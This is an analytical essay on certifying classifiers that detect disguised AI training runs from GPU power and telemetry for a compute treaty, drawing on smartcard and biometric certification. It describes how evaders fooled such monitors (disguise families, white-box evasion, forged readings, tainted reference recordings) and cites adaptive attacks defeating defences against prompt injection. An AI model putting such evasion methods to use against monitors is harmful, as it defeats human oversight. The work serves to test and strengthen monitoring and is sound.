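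*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) demonstrated an attack on digital signatures made by a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts. For each signature, the chip picks a secret number that it must use only once, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the permanent key. Part of the signing calculation took slightly longer for some numbers than for others, and a probe held near the chip could pick up the difference. The flaw went unnoticed in Infineon's software for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

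If those 80 evaluations had been independent and each had just a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would have been 0.95^80, or less than 2%. So either each evaluation had only a tiny chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations shared a blind spot. The second explanation is very plausible. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later re-evaluations, and many of the certificates that Roche counted cover successive versions of the same chips. Repeated certification is weak evidence of resistance if evaluators look in the same places each time.

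Minerva shows that an evaluation can also miss an attack path created by combining certified parts. The smartcard used a separately certified library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. The library's documents said that the fast functions had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power draw. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake. Each certificate referred to documents that were accurate about their own part. A workload classifier that relies on certified sensors, chips and software could have the same kind of weakness where those parts meet.

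Some of the attacks that evaluators miss are simple and cheap. Patel recalls a certified device for entering bank PINs that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside, an attack no evaluator had thought of.

A break in one product can also affect others. In the ROCA case, a June 2017 memo to EU governments named two vulnerable products. Estonia's national identity cards contained a different certified chip with the same flawed library, and Estonia did not learn that they were affected until September, shortly before an election in which people could use the cards to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues later found 16 certificates directly linked to the flaw and 119 more that referred to those. If several countries built classifiers on the same code, one evasion could work against all of them, so a treaty body would need a list of which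 countries use which code before the first break.

### Would a second laboratory give the same score?

Nobody appears to have published a study in which several laboratories scored the same product independently. Outsiders can't easily run one, because laboratories keep their steps, tools and results confidential. Developers can also contest a score before certification, so consistent certificates would not prove that the laboratories' initial scores agreed.

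The indirect evidence suggests that evaluators have wide discretion. Malacario and colleagues cite an earlier criticism that the methodology is too generic, abstract and subjective. Patel contrasts vulnerability analysis with the testing of ordinary functions, for which the standards prescribe detailed steps. No standard can prescribe how to find an unknown flaw, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

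A Polish laboratory has published its attack-potential calculation from an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation of software that authorises electronic signatures (Andrukiewicz and Krawiec, 2025, in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*). The laboratory found no recognised catalogue of attacks on software at that level, so it designed its own test and scored it with a table adapted from a French scheme. The test received 7 points for time, 8 for multiple experts, 11 for critical knowledge (the evaluators had read the source code), 1 for access and 2 for tools. The total was 29, against a threshold of 25.

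Another laboratory might reasonably decide that one expert could have done the work and that the source code was only sensitive. Under the general table, those changes would remove 2 and 4 points, and together they would bring the total down to 23, below the threshold.

The laboratory also had an unusual purpose for the calculation, which was to prove that its testing was demanding enough for AVA_VAN.5. A 29-point test does show that the laboratory tried a difficult attack, but not whether easier attacks would work. A red team could make the same mistake with a workload classifier if it tried one sophisticated disguise, failed, and reported that the classifier resists sophisticated evaders, when a crude trick would have worked.

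Scoring errors can also go uncorrected because evaluators score attacks before testing them. In the procedure that Malacario and colleagues describe, the evaluator first estimates an attack's score on paper and classifies the attack as residual if the score is above the claimed level. The laboratory then tests only the remaining attacks. If an estimate wrongly puts an attack above that level, the laboratory skips the experiment that would have exposed the error.

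### Certificates in bulk

Famous breaks are weak evidence of how often certificates fail. Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and used software to match the products to a public US database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, about 7%. Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product's certification.

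The 7% is not a failure rate, because the software could link only 684 certificates to a product entry in the database. The 362 are more than half of those, but that share is misleading too, because products often get an entry only after somebody has reported a flaw in them. When the researchers checked a sample of matches by hand, about one in ten was wrong. Even a correctly matched flaw may lie outside the target of evaluation or require a stronger attacker than the certificate covers.

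The comparison between levels is more useful. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are negative if higher levels go with fewer or milder flaws. The AVA_VAN level had a correlation of −0.08 with the number of vulnerabilities and −0.34 with their average severity, so products that underwent more demanding vulnerability analysis tended to have noticeably milder flaws but hardly fewer of them. The analysis may not be the cause, since products certified at high levels are often simpler and made by more careful companies. The comparison also leaves out smartcards, where the highest ratings are common, because that industry rarely reports its flaws to the database.

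The study also found certificates that excluded potential problems from the evaluation. The certificate for one network camera assumed that no attacker could connect to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. Several developers said that newly discovered flaws fell outside the target of evaluation, and gave their reasons only in a confidential report. Treaty parties would therefore have to read the assumptions behind a classifier's grade before relying on it.

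Patel's survey sorts evaluation failures into nine classes, from badly drawn boundaries to products that change after certification. It relies on public documents and on experience at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and it does not estimate how common each class is. Patel observes that products are tested less thoroughly where testing is difficult, and that the certificate does not show where this happened. This applies directly to classifiers, because a laboratory can stage a disguised training run on eight chips far more easily than one on ten thousand. Patel also wants evaluators to confirm that a product rejects bad input for the right reason. A classifier might catch every disguised job in a test because of a quirk in the test setup that would be absent from a real evasion attempt.

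### Were the ratings wrong?

Defenders of certification can reply that a rating is a claim about how much effort an attack would take, not a guarantee of invulnerability, so a break after many years of expert work may be consistent with it. Roche, who found EUCLEAK, gives them some support. The project spanned two years, including long pauses and a period when Roche had given it up. The attack needs physical access, custom software and technical skill, and Roche still considers using a vulnerable YubiKey safer than using no such device.

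This reply can be checked against the scoring tables. On ENISA's smartcard table, the two years spent on EUCLEAK count as "over four months" and add 6 points. The researchers needed no secret samples or documents, because they bought a cheap card with a similar chip on which they could load their own keys. Depending on the ratings for expertise and equipment, identification scores 12 to 16 points and exploitation 7 to 11, for a total of 19 to 27. The highest total would satisfy AVA_VAN.4, which requires 25 points, but not AVA_VAN.5, which requires 31.

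The general table gives a different answer. If the work took more than six months in total, time alone scores 19 points. An expert adds 6 and easy access adds 1, bringing the total to at least 26, which is enough for High. If only three months of the two years were spent working, the total is between 17 and 21, and the product falls to Enhanced-Basic or Moderate. Whether EUCLEAK contradicted the certificates therefore depends on which table one uses and how one counts the time spent on an interrupted project.

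ROCA is harder to defend. Even with the maximum for time and expertise in the identification phase, and a week of rented computing on thousands of processors in the exploitation phase, the attack scores about 24 points on the smartcard table, seven short of High. A certification body with more information could rate it differently, but to reach High it would have to find much more effort in an attack that needs only a public key and some computing time.

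A fairer defence is that the laboratories could not have known about the attack and may have done competent work by the standards of the time. Roche knows of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm that Infineon used, and one published paper had described the algorithm as safe in such settings. This matters when assigning blame, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether the key is safe.

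The certification bodies responded gradually. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's BSI, which had certified many of the chips, issued three new certificates for security chips with corrected software. Not all other products could be updated, and for some the BSI referred to the owners' risk management. Roche (2025), in a set of conference slides titled *EUCLEAK*, lists nine further AVA_VAN.5 certificates issued after the disclosure and marks each "Vulnerable ECC Library". The slides don't specify whether the laboratories' certification covered the flawed library. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes a request to the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack in late 2024, months after Roche published it.

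A smartcard flaw that stays hidden for 14 years and then takes an expert to exploit may be tolerable, because issuers replace the cards every few years anyway and each theft affects one key. A late discovery is less tolerable for a treaty body, which cannot undo a training run that an evader has already finished.

### Giving the evaluator everything

Giving the evaluator every advantage improves the odds of finding a low-effort attack. In a worst-case evaluation, the evaluator knows the full design, has the source code, can choose the keys and may control the random numbers that the product's defenses use. The evaluator tries to build the strongest attack possible under those conditions, then works out how much harder it would be for someone with less information.

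In *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, Azouaoui and colleagues (2020) examine how close evaluations of this kind can get to a product's true level of security against side-channel attacks, which use measurements such as power draw or timing. They divide an attack into steps, from taking the measurements to recovering the key, and ask whether the best known method for each step is provably optimal or just a rule of thumb. Where it is a rule of thumb, a better method may exist, and the evaluator may overstate the product's security.

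*Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations* (Bronchain and Standaert, 2020) shows how much a standard test can miss. The researchers studied a protected encryption program that the French cybersecurity agency had published for research. A standard preliminary test had found no leak in 100,000 measurements. Using their knowledge of the code, the researchers attacked the protections one by one and recovered the full key from fewer than 2,000 measurements. Some of the steps were straightforward for someone who had read the code but hard to automate without that knowledge.

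Common Criteria lets laboratories use source code and open samples, but it adds points to an attack's difficulty rating for each. Those points are reasonable if attackers can't get either one. But the EUCLEAK researchers found a substitute for an open sample in an ordinary online shop. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the researchers who attacked Google's Titan security key used public certification reports to find similar cards to practise on.

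A state that hosts a classifier in its own data centres would have months or years to study it, and its intelligence services might steal the code. A treaty body would be wise to assume from the start that an evader knows the classifier's internals, and to give no points for secrecy. This would lower the rating, but a leak would not reduce it further.

Even an evaluator with full knowledge may miss the easiest attack. Roche declined an offer from Infineon to check the corrected chips and left the job to the evaluation laboratories, because they can read the source code. Laboratories had the same access in earlier evaluations at these levels, yet the flaw remained. Infineon had built in a countermeasure, a random mask meant to hide the secret number, but the mask was too small.

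### Attackers who adapt

Machine-learning researchers have had the same experience many times, and much faster. Since the 2010s, they have proposed defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. They typically tested each defence against known attacks and reported that it held. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine such defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven made the standard attacks fail without removing the underlying weakness. Using attacks designed for each defence, they defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

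Researchers responded by calling for defences to be tested against adaptive attackers, who know how the defence works and design the attack around it. That helped less than expected. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences, most of which had already undergone some adaptive testing by their developers. The developers had usually not tried hard enough, or had kept using an attack method that didn't suit the defence.

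Recent work on language models follows the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences meant to stop users or planted text from making a model misbehave. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

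A fixed set of tests contains only attacks that somebody thought of before seeing the defence. In the earlier notation, the tester chooses L in advance, and the attacker then searches the rest of A. Workload classifiers such as Rahman and Tajdari's are also learned models, so this record is probably a better guide to how they will hold up than the record of smartcards. It suggests that a classifier's first good results will not last long once capable people try to defeat it.

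Software has one advantage over chips in that teams can attack many copies cheaply and at the same time. This would let a treaty body estimate the detection rate that certificates leave out. Suppose two teams work separately and find 12 and 10 evasions, with 6 on both lists. If each team's finds are a random sample, the total number of evasions is about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if both teams learned the same methods and overlook the same things, as the laboratories that examined Infineon's chips apparently did. The teams should therefore come from different countries and research traditions, and at least one should work for a government that expects other parties to cheat.

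## What counts as defeating a workload classifier

An attacker who extracts a secret key from a smartcard has broken it, because the card should never release the key. A workload classifier, however, makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. In one overall test, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work, so missing about one training job in a hundred is normal for it. Before a laboratory can score the effort behind an evasion, the parties have to agree on how badly the classifier must perform to count as defeated.

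### Five terms of the claim

A certificate would have to fix:

- the forbidden activity and its size
- the period within which the classifier must catch it
- the detection rate, meaning the share of cases it must catch
- the false-alarm rate on permitted work
- the measurements that everyone assumes to be genuine

Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier to tell whether a monitored chip is training a model, but a treaty may forbid only some training. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, for example, allows small runs. If the classifier flagged a small, legal run, it would be correct by the researchers' standard but would raise a false alarm under the treaty. The size of run that a treaty forbids also determines what an evader has to achieve. A disguise that works for an hour defeats a classifier that is supposed to catch any training, but not one that is supposed to catch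 runs that take a month.

The period matters because nobody can undo a finished run. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in training. A thousand such chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and ten thousand reach it in under three. If a classifier needs a week to raise the alarm, the run on the larger cluster will have finished before anyone can stop it. The period also affects how much computing a laboratory needs for a test. A full run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours. If the classifier has to catch the run on its first day, the laboratory needs to stage only that day, which takes 24,000 chip-hours on a thousand chips.

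Without an agreed detection rate, an inspector could call a single missed run a defeat, and a developer could dismiss any number of misses as bad luck. The rate also determines how many tests the laboratory needs. If the laboratory stages 59 independent runs with the same disguise and the classifier catches them all, it can be 95% confident that the true detection rate for that disguise is at least 95%. A classifier with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59, since 0.95^59 is about 0.048. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 runs, again with no misses.

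The detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. A program that labels every job as training catches every evader, however skilled or well funded, so it would get the highest resistance level, but it would be useless because inspectors would have to investigate every job. The false-alarm rate also needs a unit. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works on 30-second stretches. If 3.06% of the stretches from honest work set off an alarm, one chip running inference around the clock causes about 88 false alarms a day.

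The detection rate and the false-alarm rate have to be measured at the same alarm threshold. Otherwise a developer could measure detection at a low threshold and false alarms at a high one, and report two good rates that the classifier never achieves together.

Finally, the certificate has to list the readings assumed to be genuine, because an evader who can replace them with a recording of permitted work doesn't need to disguise the prohibited work.

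### Mechanisms that work by chance

Evaluators dealt with imperfect mechanisms before Common Criteria existed. Even a good password can be guessed by luck. For this reason, Europe's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC, 1991) required a "strength of mechanisms" rating. The rating described how well a product's critical mechanisms withstood a direct attack, which exploits a weakness in the mechanism's own principles rather than bypassing it.

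Mechanisms were rated basic, medium or high. A basic mechanism protected against accidents, but a knowledgeable attacker might defeat it. A medium mechanism protected against attackers with limited opportunities or resources. Only attackers with great expertise, opportunity and resources could defeat a mechanism rated high, and evaluators had to judge a successful attack to be "beyond normal practicality". The definitions included no error rates or amounts of time.

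In *Making Sense of Smart Card Security Certifications*, Reid and Looi (2000) surveyed certificates for bank cards. Every ITSEC certificate in their sample claimed the high rating, but every one also limited its scope in an important way. Some left out the chip itself, and others covered the card only until the end of factory testing, before any customer had it. ITSEC also left unclear whether to count the time an attacker spends studying a card. An attacker might need a long time to take one card apart and then only seconds to break the next, so Reid and Looi note that the same card could deserve a basic or a high rating depending on whether the study time counted. A classifier's developer could just as easily get a high grade by choosing narrow terms, for example by promising to catch only runs that last a year.

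The current general methodology, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), replaces the verbal ratings with a calculation of how long guessing takes, like the one for the pass number. Evaluators have to assume the worst about human choices, so that example assumes four digits even though users may choose six. They also have to check the developer's figures themselves, such as how many guesses the system allows per minute.

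This calculation accounts for luck only by using the average time to succeed, which is 42 hours. An attacker who gives up after one hour still has a 1.2% chance of success (60 tries out of 5,026 possible numbers), which the score does not reflect.

Converting the chance of success into the time needed for repeated attempts makes sense for guessing a pass number, because a wrong guess delays the attacker by only a few minutes. An evader who fails once may face an inspection and lose the whole project, so it can't keep trying until a disguise works. For a treaty, the claim should therefore state the detection rate separately from the attack-potential score.

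### How certifiers test for fake fingers and faces

The closest precedent is biometric spoof detection. A fingerprint reader or face-recognition system may contain a classifier that decides whether its input comes from a real person or a fake, such as a gelatine finger or a printed photo. Like a workload classifier, it makes errors, and people design inputs to fool it. ISO/IEC (2020) published standard 19989-3 for evaluating such systems under Common Criteria, because the general rules lacked suitable criteria. By March 2026, ISO/IEC had marked it for revision.

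The evaluation has two parts. In the functional test, the evaluator measures error rates on a standard set of fakes. In the vulnerability assessment, the evaluator tries to build a fake that gets past the classifier, using no more effort than the claimed resistance level allows.

ISO/IEC (2024) defines the error rates in a companion standard, 30107-3. It groups fakes into species by how they are made. Let e(s) be the share of attempts with species s that the system accepts as real. For attackers up to a level L, the relevant error rate is the highest e(s) among the tested species that need attack potential L or less. As with disguised workloads, this is the worst case, but only among fakes that these attackers could use.

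Suppose a face recognition system accepts 1% of printed photos (Basic effort), 4% of paper masks (Enhanced-Basic effort), and 30% of silicone masks (High effort). Its error rate is 4% against Enhanced-Basic attackers and 30% against High ones. The average of the three, about 12%, is not the error rate against attackers at any of these levels.

Testers report a spoof detector's error rate on genuine users separately from its error rate on fakes, and the standard forbids them to average the two. The standard gives the example of a system that accepts no fakes but turns away 65% of genuine users at one threshold, and accepts 41% of fakes but turns away only 1% of genuine users at another. For complete systems, however, testers must also report the sum of the two rates, and by that measure the second threshold is better, at 42% against 65%. A treaty party that fears secret training more than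 needless inspections might well prefer the first.

A product can have a good error rate in the functional test and still fail a Common Criteria evaluation. It fails if the evaluator can build even one "golden fake", the standard's term for a fake that works repeatedly, within the claimed attack potential.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways of signing in without passwords, uses a simpler scheme. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) grades fakes by the effort they take:

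| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Example for faces | Species tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to a day | layman | standard | printed photo | 6 |
| B | up to a week | proficient | standard or specialised | paper mask | 8 |
| C | over a week | expert | specialised or bespoke | silicone mask | none |

For each species, the laboratory makes one fake for each of 15 people and tries each fake ten times, giving 150 attempts. A sign-in device earns the stricter grade if it accepts at most 10 of the 150 (7%), and the looser grade if it accepts at most 22 (15%). The limit applies to each species separately, so good results on photos cannot make up for poor results on masks. The threshold stays the same in all the tests, including those on genuine users.

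FIDO's rule is more lenient than the Common Criteria rule. If one gelatine finger fools a device on all ten tries and the other 14 fakes of that species always fail, the device has accepted 10 of 150 attempts. It still gets FIDO's stricter grade, although a Common Criteria evaluator would count that finger as a golden fake.

According to ISO/IEC's testing standard, the scoring scheme from BEAT, a European research project, counts an attack's success rate among the factors of attack potential. That may work for a thief who can try again, but for a treaty it has the same drawback as the pass-number calculation, because it hides the detection rate in a total score.

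### What carries over to workload classifiers

The most useful idea is to measure the detection rate for each type of disguise, grade the disguises by the effort they require, and report the lowest rate up to each grade. A treaty party could then see what detection rate to expect against a small company or a state. ISO/IEC also warns that the measured rates give no information about untested types of attack, and this applies equally to classifiers.

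FIDO also measures how often a device mistakes one person for another when the impostor simply presents their own finger. The FIDO Alliance notes that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. A classifier's accuracy on honest workloads has the same limitation.

The laboratory has to check that each fake is a fair test, for example by trying it on a similar reader without spoof detection. The equivalent check for a disguised training run is whether it still produces a useful model. An evasion that ruins the training does not count as defeating the classifier, and catching a clumsy disguise that no evader would use should not count in the classifier's favor. A disguise that only slows the training is harder to judge, and the throughput penalty measures the slowdown.

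The legitimate test cases need as much care as the fakes. ISO/IEC points out that a tester could exclude anyone whose fingers aren't perfectly clean, although real users often have dirty ones. Similarly, a developer could test for false alarms only on typical inference and leave out unusual scientific computing or small, legal training runs. The host of a monitored facility might also want false alarms, because if its permitted work keeps setting off the classifier, the parties may agree to raise the threshold, which would make it easier to hide prohibited work.

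Other parts of the FIDO scheme fit workload classifiers less well. The scheme tests against impostors, who have to pass for a particular person. ISO/IEC distinguishes them from concealers, who only want to avoid recognition. Someone hiding training from a classifier resembles a concealer, so impostors' success rates are of little use in estimating how hard it is to hide training.

FIDO laboratories also have to give the vendor their recipes for the fakes well before testing. If a treaty body disclosed its disguises in the same way, the developer of a learned classifier could add them to the training data, and the test would then show only that the classifier recognises disguises it was trained on. FIDO partly offsets this by requiring four of the eight Level B species of fake to be tailored to the product's technology, but a treaty body should keep at least some disguises secret until the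 test.

The largest gap is at the top of the scale, where FIDO does not test Level C. That level starts with experts who spend more than a week, and a state would begin well above that minimum.

FIDO already makes a cautious assumption that a treaty would need, which is that attackers can buy the product and study it. Secrecy and limited access therefore add nothing to a fake's grade.

### Ten looks at the same run

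A classifier can usually examine a run more than once, and a month-long run thousands of times, so a low detection rate per look could be enough if the looks are independent. The lowest rate that Rahman and Tajdari report for a disguise new to their final classifier is 43%. At that rate, ten independent looks would all miss with probability 0.57^10, or about 0.4%, so the classifier would catch the run about 99.6% of the time.

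The same arithmetic raises the false-alarm rate. If each look at honest work has a 3.06% chance of a false alarm, ten looks produce at least one about 27% of the time. The parties can reduce this by requiring several flags before an alarm counts:

| Flags needed in ten looks | Disguised runs caught | Honest jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 0.3% |

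The certificate would have to include this rule along with the threshold, since changing it changes both rates.

All of these figures depend on the strong assumption of independence. FIDO uses the same formula for fingerprint readers, where the assumption is more reasonable. The stored fingers differ from each other, so a match with one makes a match with the next only slightly more likely, if at all. If a stranger's finger matches one stored finger with probability r, it matches at least one of B stored fingers with probability 1 − (1 − r)^B. A reader with a false-match rate of 1 in 50,000 can therefore store five fingers and stay within FIDO's limit of 1 in 10,000.

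Ten looks at one training run give much more similar results, because the evader uses the same disguise throughout. Suppose the classifier catches the same 43% of disguised runs at every look and always misses the other 57%. A single look catches 43% of the runs, as before, but ten looks, or even ten thousand, also catch only 43%.

The truth may lie in between. If 30% of disguised runs escape every look, and each look at the remaining runs has a 61% chance of success, a single look again catches 43% overall. Ten looks catch almost 70%, and further looks cannot raise the rate above that limit. Because the single-look rate is the same in all these cases, a laboratory would have to follow complete runs, count how many escape every look, and use that number in the certificate.

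Checking more chips doesn't necessarily help either, because chips working on the same job may all show the same disguised pattern. A different kind of sensor is more promising, provided the same disguise doesn't work against both kinds. False alarms can also repeat, because an unusual but legal job may set off the classifier at every check. The table therefore probably understates how often some honest users would face an inspection.

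### Fooling the classifier or forging its readings

Biometric certifiers treat a fake shown to the camera differently from an injection attack, in which the attacker feeds a stored image directly into the software. FIDO leaves injection attacks out of its spoof tests. Makers of systems that check a person's identity remotely have to document their protections against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents, but FIDO does not yet require the laboratory to attempt an attack. A proposed standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection and leaves the testing of physical fakes to other standards.

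A treaty needs the same division between evasion and forgery. An operator evades the classifier by changing the work so that genuine measurements look innocent, and commits forgery by changing what the monitor receives while the work stays the same. Some interference falls between the two, such as altering a sensor's surroundings so that the sensor accurately reports a misleading value. The certificate has to state which assessment covers such cases, or each laboratory may leave them to the other.

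The two attacks require different defences and different evaluators. Better training data may help a classifier against evasion, but it does nothing against forged readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on three protections. The operator must be unable to tamper with the readings inside the chip. The readings sent to the monitor must be signed, with a safeguard against resending old ones. The monitoring software must prove that it is the approved version. Hardware-security laboratories already know how to attack protections of this kind, and the existing Common Criteria tables suit these protections better than they suit the classifier.

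The treaty body would then have two ratings, and the lower one would limit the whole system's rating. If fooling the classifier takes more than High effort but forging its readings takes only Enhanced-Basic effort, the system resists attackers only up to Basic. Evaluators would also have to try combining the two attacks, because forging one reading might make it much easier to disguise the rest.

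With numbers chosen purely for illustration, a certificate for the classifier could make this claim:

Version 2.1 of the classifier, running on the listed chips at its certified threshold, raised an alarm within 24 hours on at least 95% of undeclared training runs large enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP. It met that rate for each evasion that the evaluators devised within Moderate attack potential. At the same threshold, it raised no more than one false alarm per facility per month on the agreed permitted work. Both results depend on the listed power and activity readings being genuine.

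## Tests of workload classifiers against disguised training

To make such a claim, a treaty body would need to know which disguises the evaluators tried, how often the classifier caught each one, and how much effort the disguises took. Researchers published several tests of workload classifiers in 2026. Their papers give detailed detection rates but very little information about effort.

### Five rounds of attack and repair

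Rahman and Tajdari ran the largest test, recording 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card to the newest data-centre chips. Of these, 446 were ordinary training, 421 were disguised training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining.

In each of five rounds, the researchers first acted as the evader and designed disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses. They then acted as the monitor and retrained the classifier on the new disguises, sometimes adding extra features. In the fifth round, the evader could also study the internals of the fourth-round classifier. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

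| Round | New disguises | Detection before retraining | Detection after retraining | Detection with the family held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | combinations of earlier ideas | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
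| 4, several chips | spreading the work across chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | exploiting the classifier's internals | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The last column comes from held-out strategy tests, in which the researchers train the classifier on all but one strategy family and test it on the one left out.

After each retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had trained on. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, but in their experiment the defender moved last in every round. A treaty body would certify a fixed version, and the evader would have time to work on it. The detection rates before retraining are closer to that situation. The lowest rate in each round rose from 6% in the first round to 71% in the fourth, then fell back to 6% once the evader could inspect the classifier's internals.

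Rahman and Tajdari did not try a white-box attack on the final classifier. The fifth-round disguises exploited the previous version, so the 43–87% range measures only how well they carry over to a version the evader had not seen. An evader who studied the final version might do much better. Rahman and Tajdari call theft of the classifier a disaster scenario, but the 2026 forum post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* treats inside knowledge as the normal case.

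### What held-out tests measure

A held-out strategy test simulates an evader who uses a disguise the monitor has never seen. It is a much better guide for a treaty than the 98.2% accuracy Rahman and Tajdari report for their whole collection, because that figure comes from classifiers trained on other runs of the same disguises.

The held-out detection rate averaged 95.2% over the 18 families that needed no inside knowledge, and 92.2% over all 20. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote the held-out average as 98.2%, apparently confusing it with the accuracy on the whole collection.) Fifteen families had rates above 90%, and the other five had 87.4%, 87.3%, 80.4%, 59.1% and 42.6%. A certifier would report the lowest rate, which is 59.1% for an evader without inside knowledge and 42.6% for one with it. The 42.6% is an average over three variants, so an evader could probably do better by choosing the one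 detected least often.

The 421 disguised runs amount to about 21 per family, which also limits what a certifier can conclude from the high scores. If a classifier caught all of 21 independent runs, the certifier could be 95% confident only that its true detection rate is above about 87%.

Held-out tests can also overstate how well a classifier detects new disguises, because its training data and design may still reflect information about the held-out family. Rahman and Tajdari's four multi-chip families are similar, so with one held out, the classifier still trains on three like it. That may be part of the reason it caught at least 99.6% of the held-out disguises. After seeing the disguises of the third and fifth rounds, the researchers also added features that made such disguises easier to spot, and removing a family from the training data does not remove those features. A certifier could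 avoid both problems by freezing the classifier before a separate team reveals its disguises.

Gargiulo and Kulp ran a similar test with their probe on the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. When tested on language models it had not been trained on, their classifier labelled 97% of the traces correctly. They then recorded 680 traces of training under four disguises, and tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving it out of the training data. The classifier caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises, and 48–88% for the fourth, which mixes a light form of training with a large amount of inference.

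That range is a 95% confidence interval, which the researchers calculated by resampling the 17 models. An interval this wide suggests that the classifier caught nearly every disguised trace for some models and very few for others. If so, an evader could choose a model whose disguised traces the classifier usually misses.

Gargiulo and Kulp raised the rate for the fourth disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during the optimizer update. They set the rule's threshold using only undisguised recordings, but they wrote the rule after seeing which disguise had evaded the classifier, so the 98% is not a fully held-out result. They did not test the rule against an evader who knows about it. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings not used to set the threshold. The researchers describe their four attacks as a first look, not a comprehensive test.

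### The same recipe on new recordings

In a Common Criteria evaluation, an independent laboratory would repeat tests like these. The closest example so far is Kimpson (2026). *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and applied them to new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained without disguised runs completely missed one disguised run. The version trained with them caught that run and two similar ones, but it also labelled every recording of prompt processing as training. Prompt processing is the part of inference in which a model reads the user's text, so any treaty that permits inference has to permit it.

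The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kimpson's measuring equipment differed and the rebuilt classifier reached only 91% accuracy on the original data. Still, nothing in either classifier's training indicated that these failures would occur. A certifier who tested for false alarms on the wrong sample of permitted work would have missed the second failure.

Kimpson's own method uses no examples of disguised training. The operator declares what the chip will run, inspectors record the power pattern of that work in advance, and the monitor raises an alarm when the chip's power pattern deviates from the recording. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows for each of five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference on a test day, typically within three seconds.

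The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The false alarm came while the chip was idle. Having none in 28 minutes of inference is statistically compatible with a rate as high as six an hour. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training, and harmless undeclared computing set off the alarm almost continuously.

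The monitor's weak point is its reference recording. In Kimpson's tests, a small amount of training in the reference could make the monitor miss hidden training later, with no other sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to control the recording procedure and periodically run known training to check that the monitor still reacts. A certificate for this kind of monitor would have to cover the recording procedure as well as the software.

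*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 conference paper, takes the opposite approach and builds its verifier only from examples of training. On a single chip, a verifier built from Llama training runs recognised the training of Qwen, a different model family. Inference and the training of an image classifier looked clearly different, while BERT, an older type of language model, fell nearer the boundary. These were all ordinary workloads, so the results show that training has a recognisable pattern but not how hard that pattern is to hide.

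### Following a run for a day

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated power readings for a whole data centre to test how much observing the same training run repeatedly helps to detect it. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. A power meter on the building's supply could pick up this rhythm, and the paper's detector tracks it as it drifts.

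The simulated evader knew the detector, its threshold and the meter, and tried eight strategies at a total of 46 settings. The detector, which raised false alarms on 1% of innocent five-minute windows, caught at least 95% of the training windows at 43 of those settings. The strongest strategy cut detection to 45%. The researchers then tried a second version of the same idea, which cut it to 27%, so the original list did not contain the best disguise.

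Next, the researchers simulated 200 day-long runs using the stronger version. With a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run, the detector caught 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Some runs escaped because the chance of detection in each window varied greatly between runs. If it had been 27% for every run, the detector would have flagged about 78 of a day's 288 windows, compared with about three at an innocent facility, and almost no run would have escaped. In 15 runs, the detector flagged 2% of the windows or fewer, barely more than for innocent work. The researchers concluded that their test would not have raised an alarm for 25 of the runs, however long it ran.

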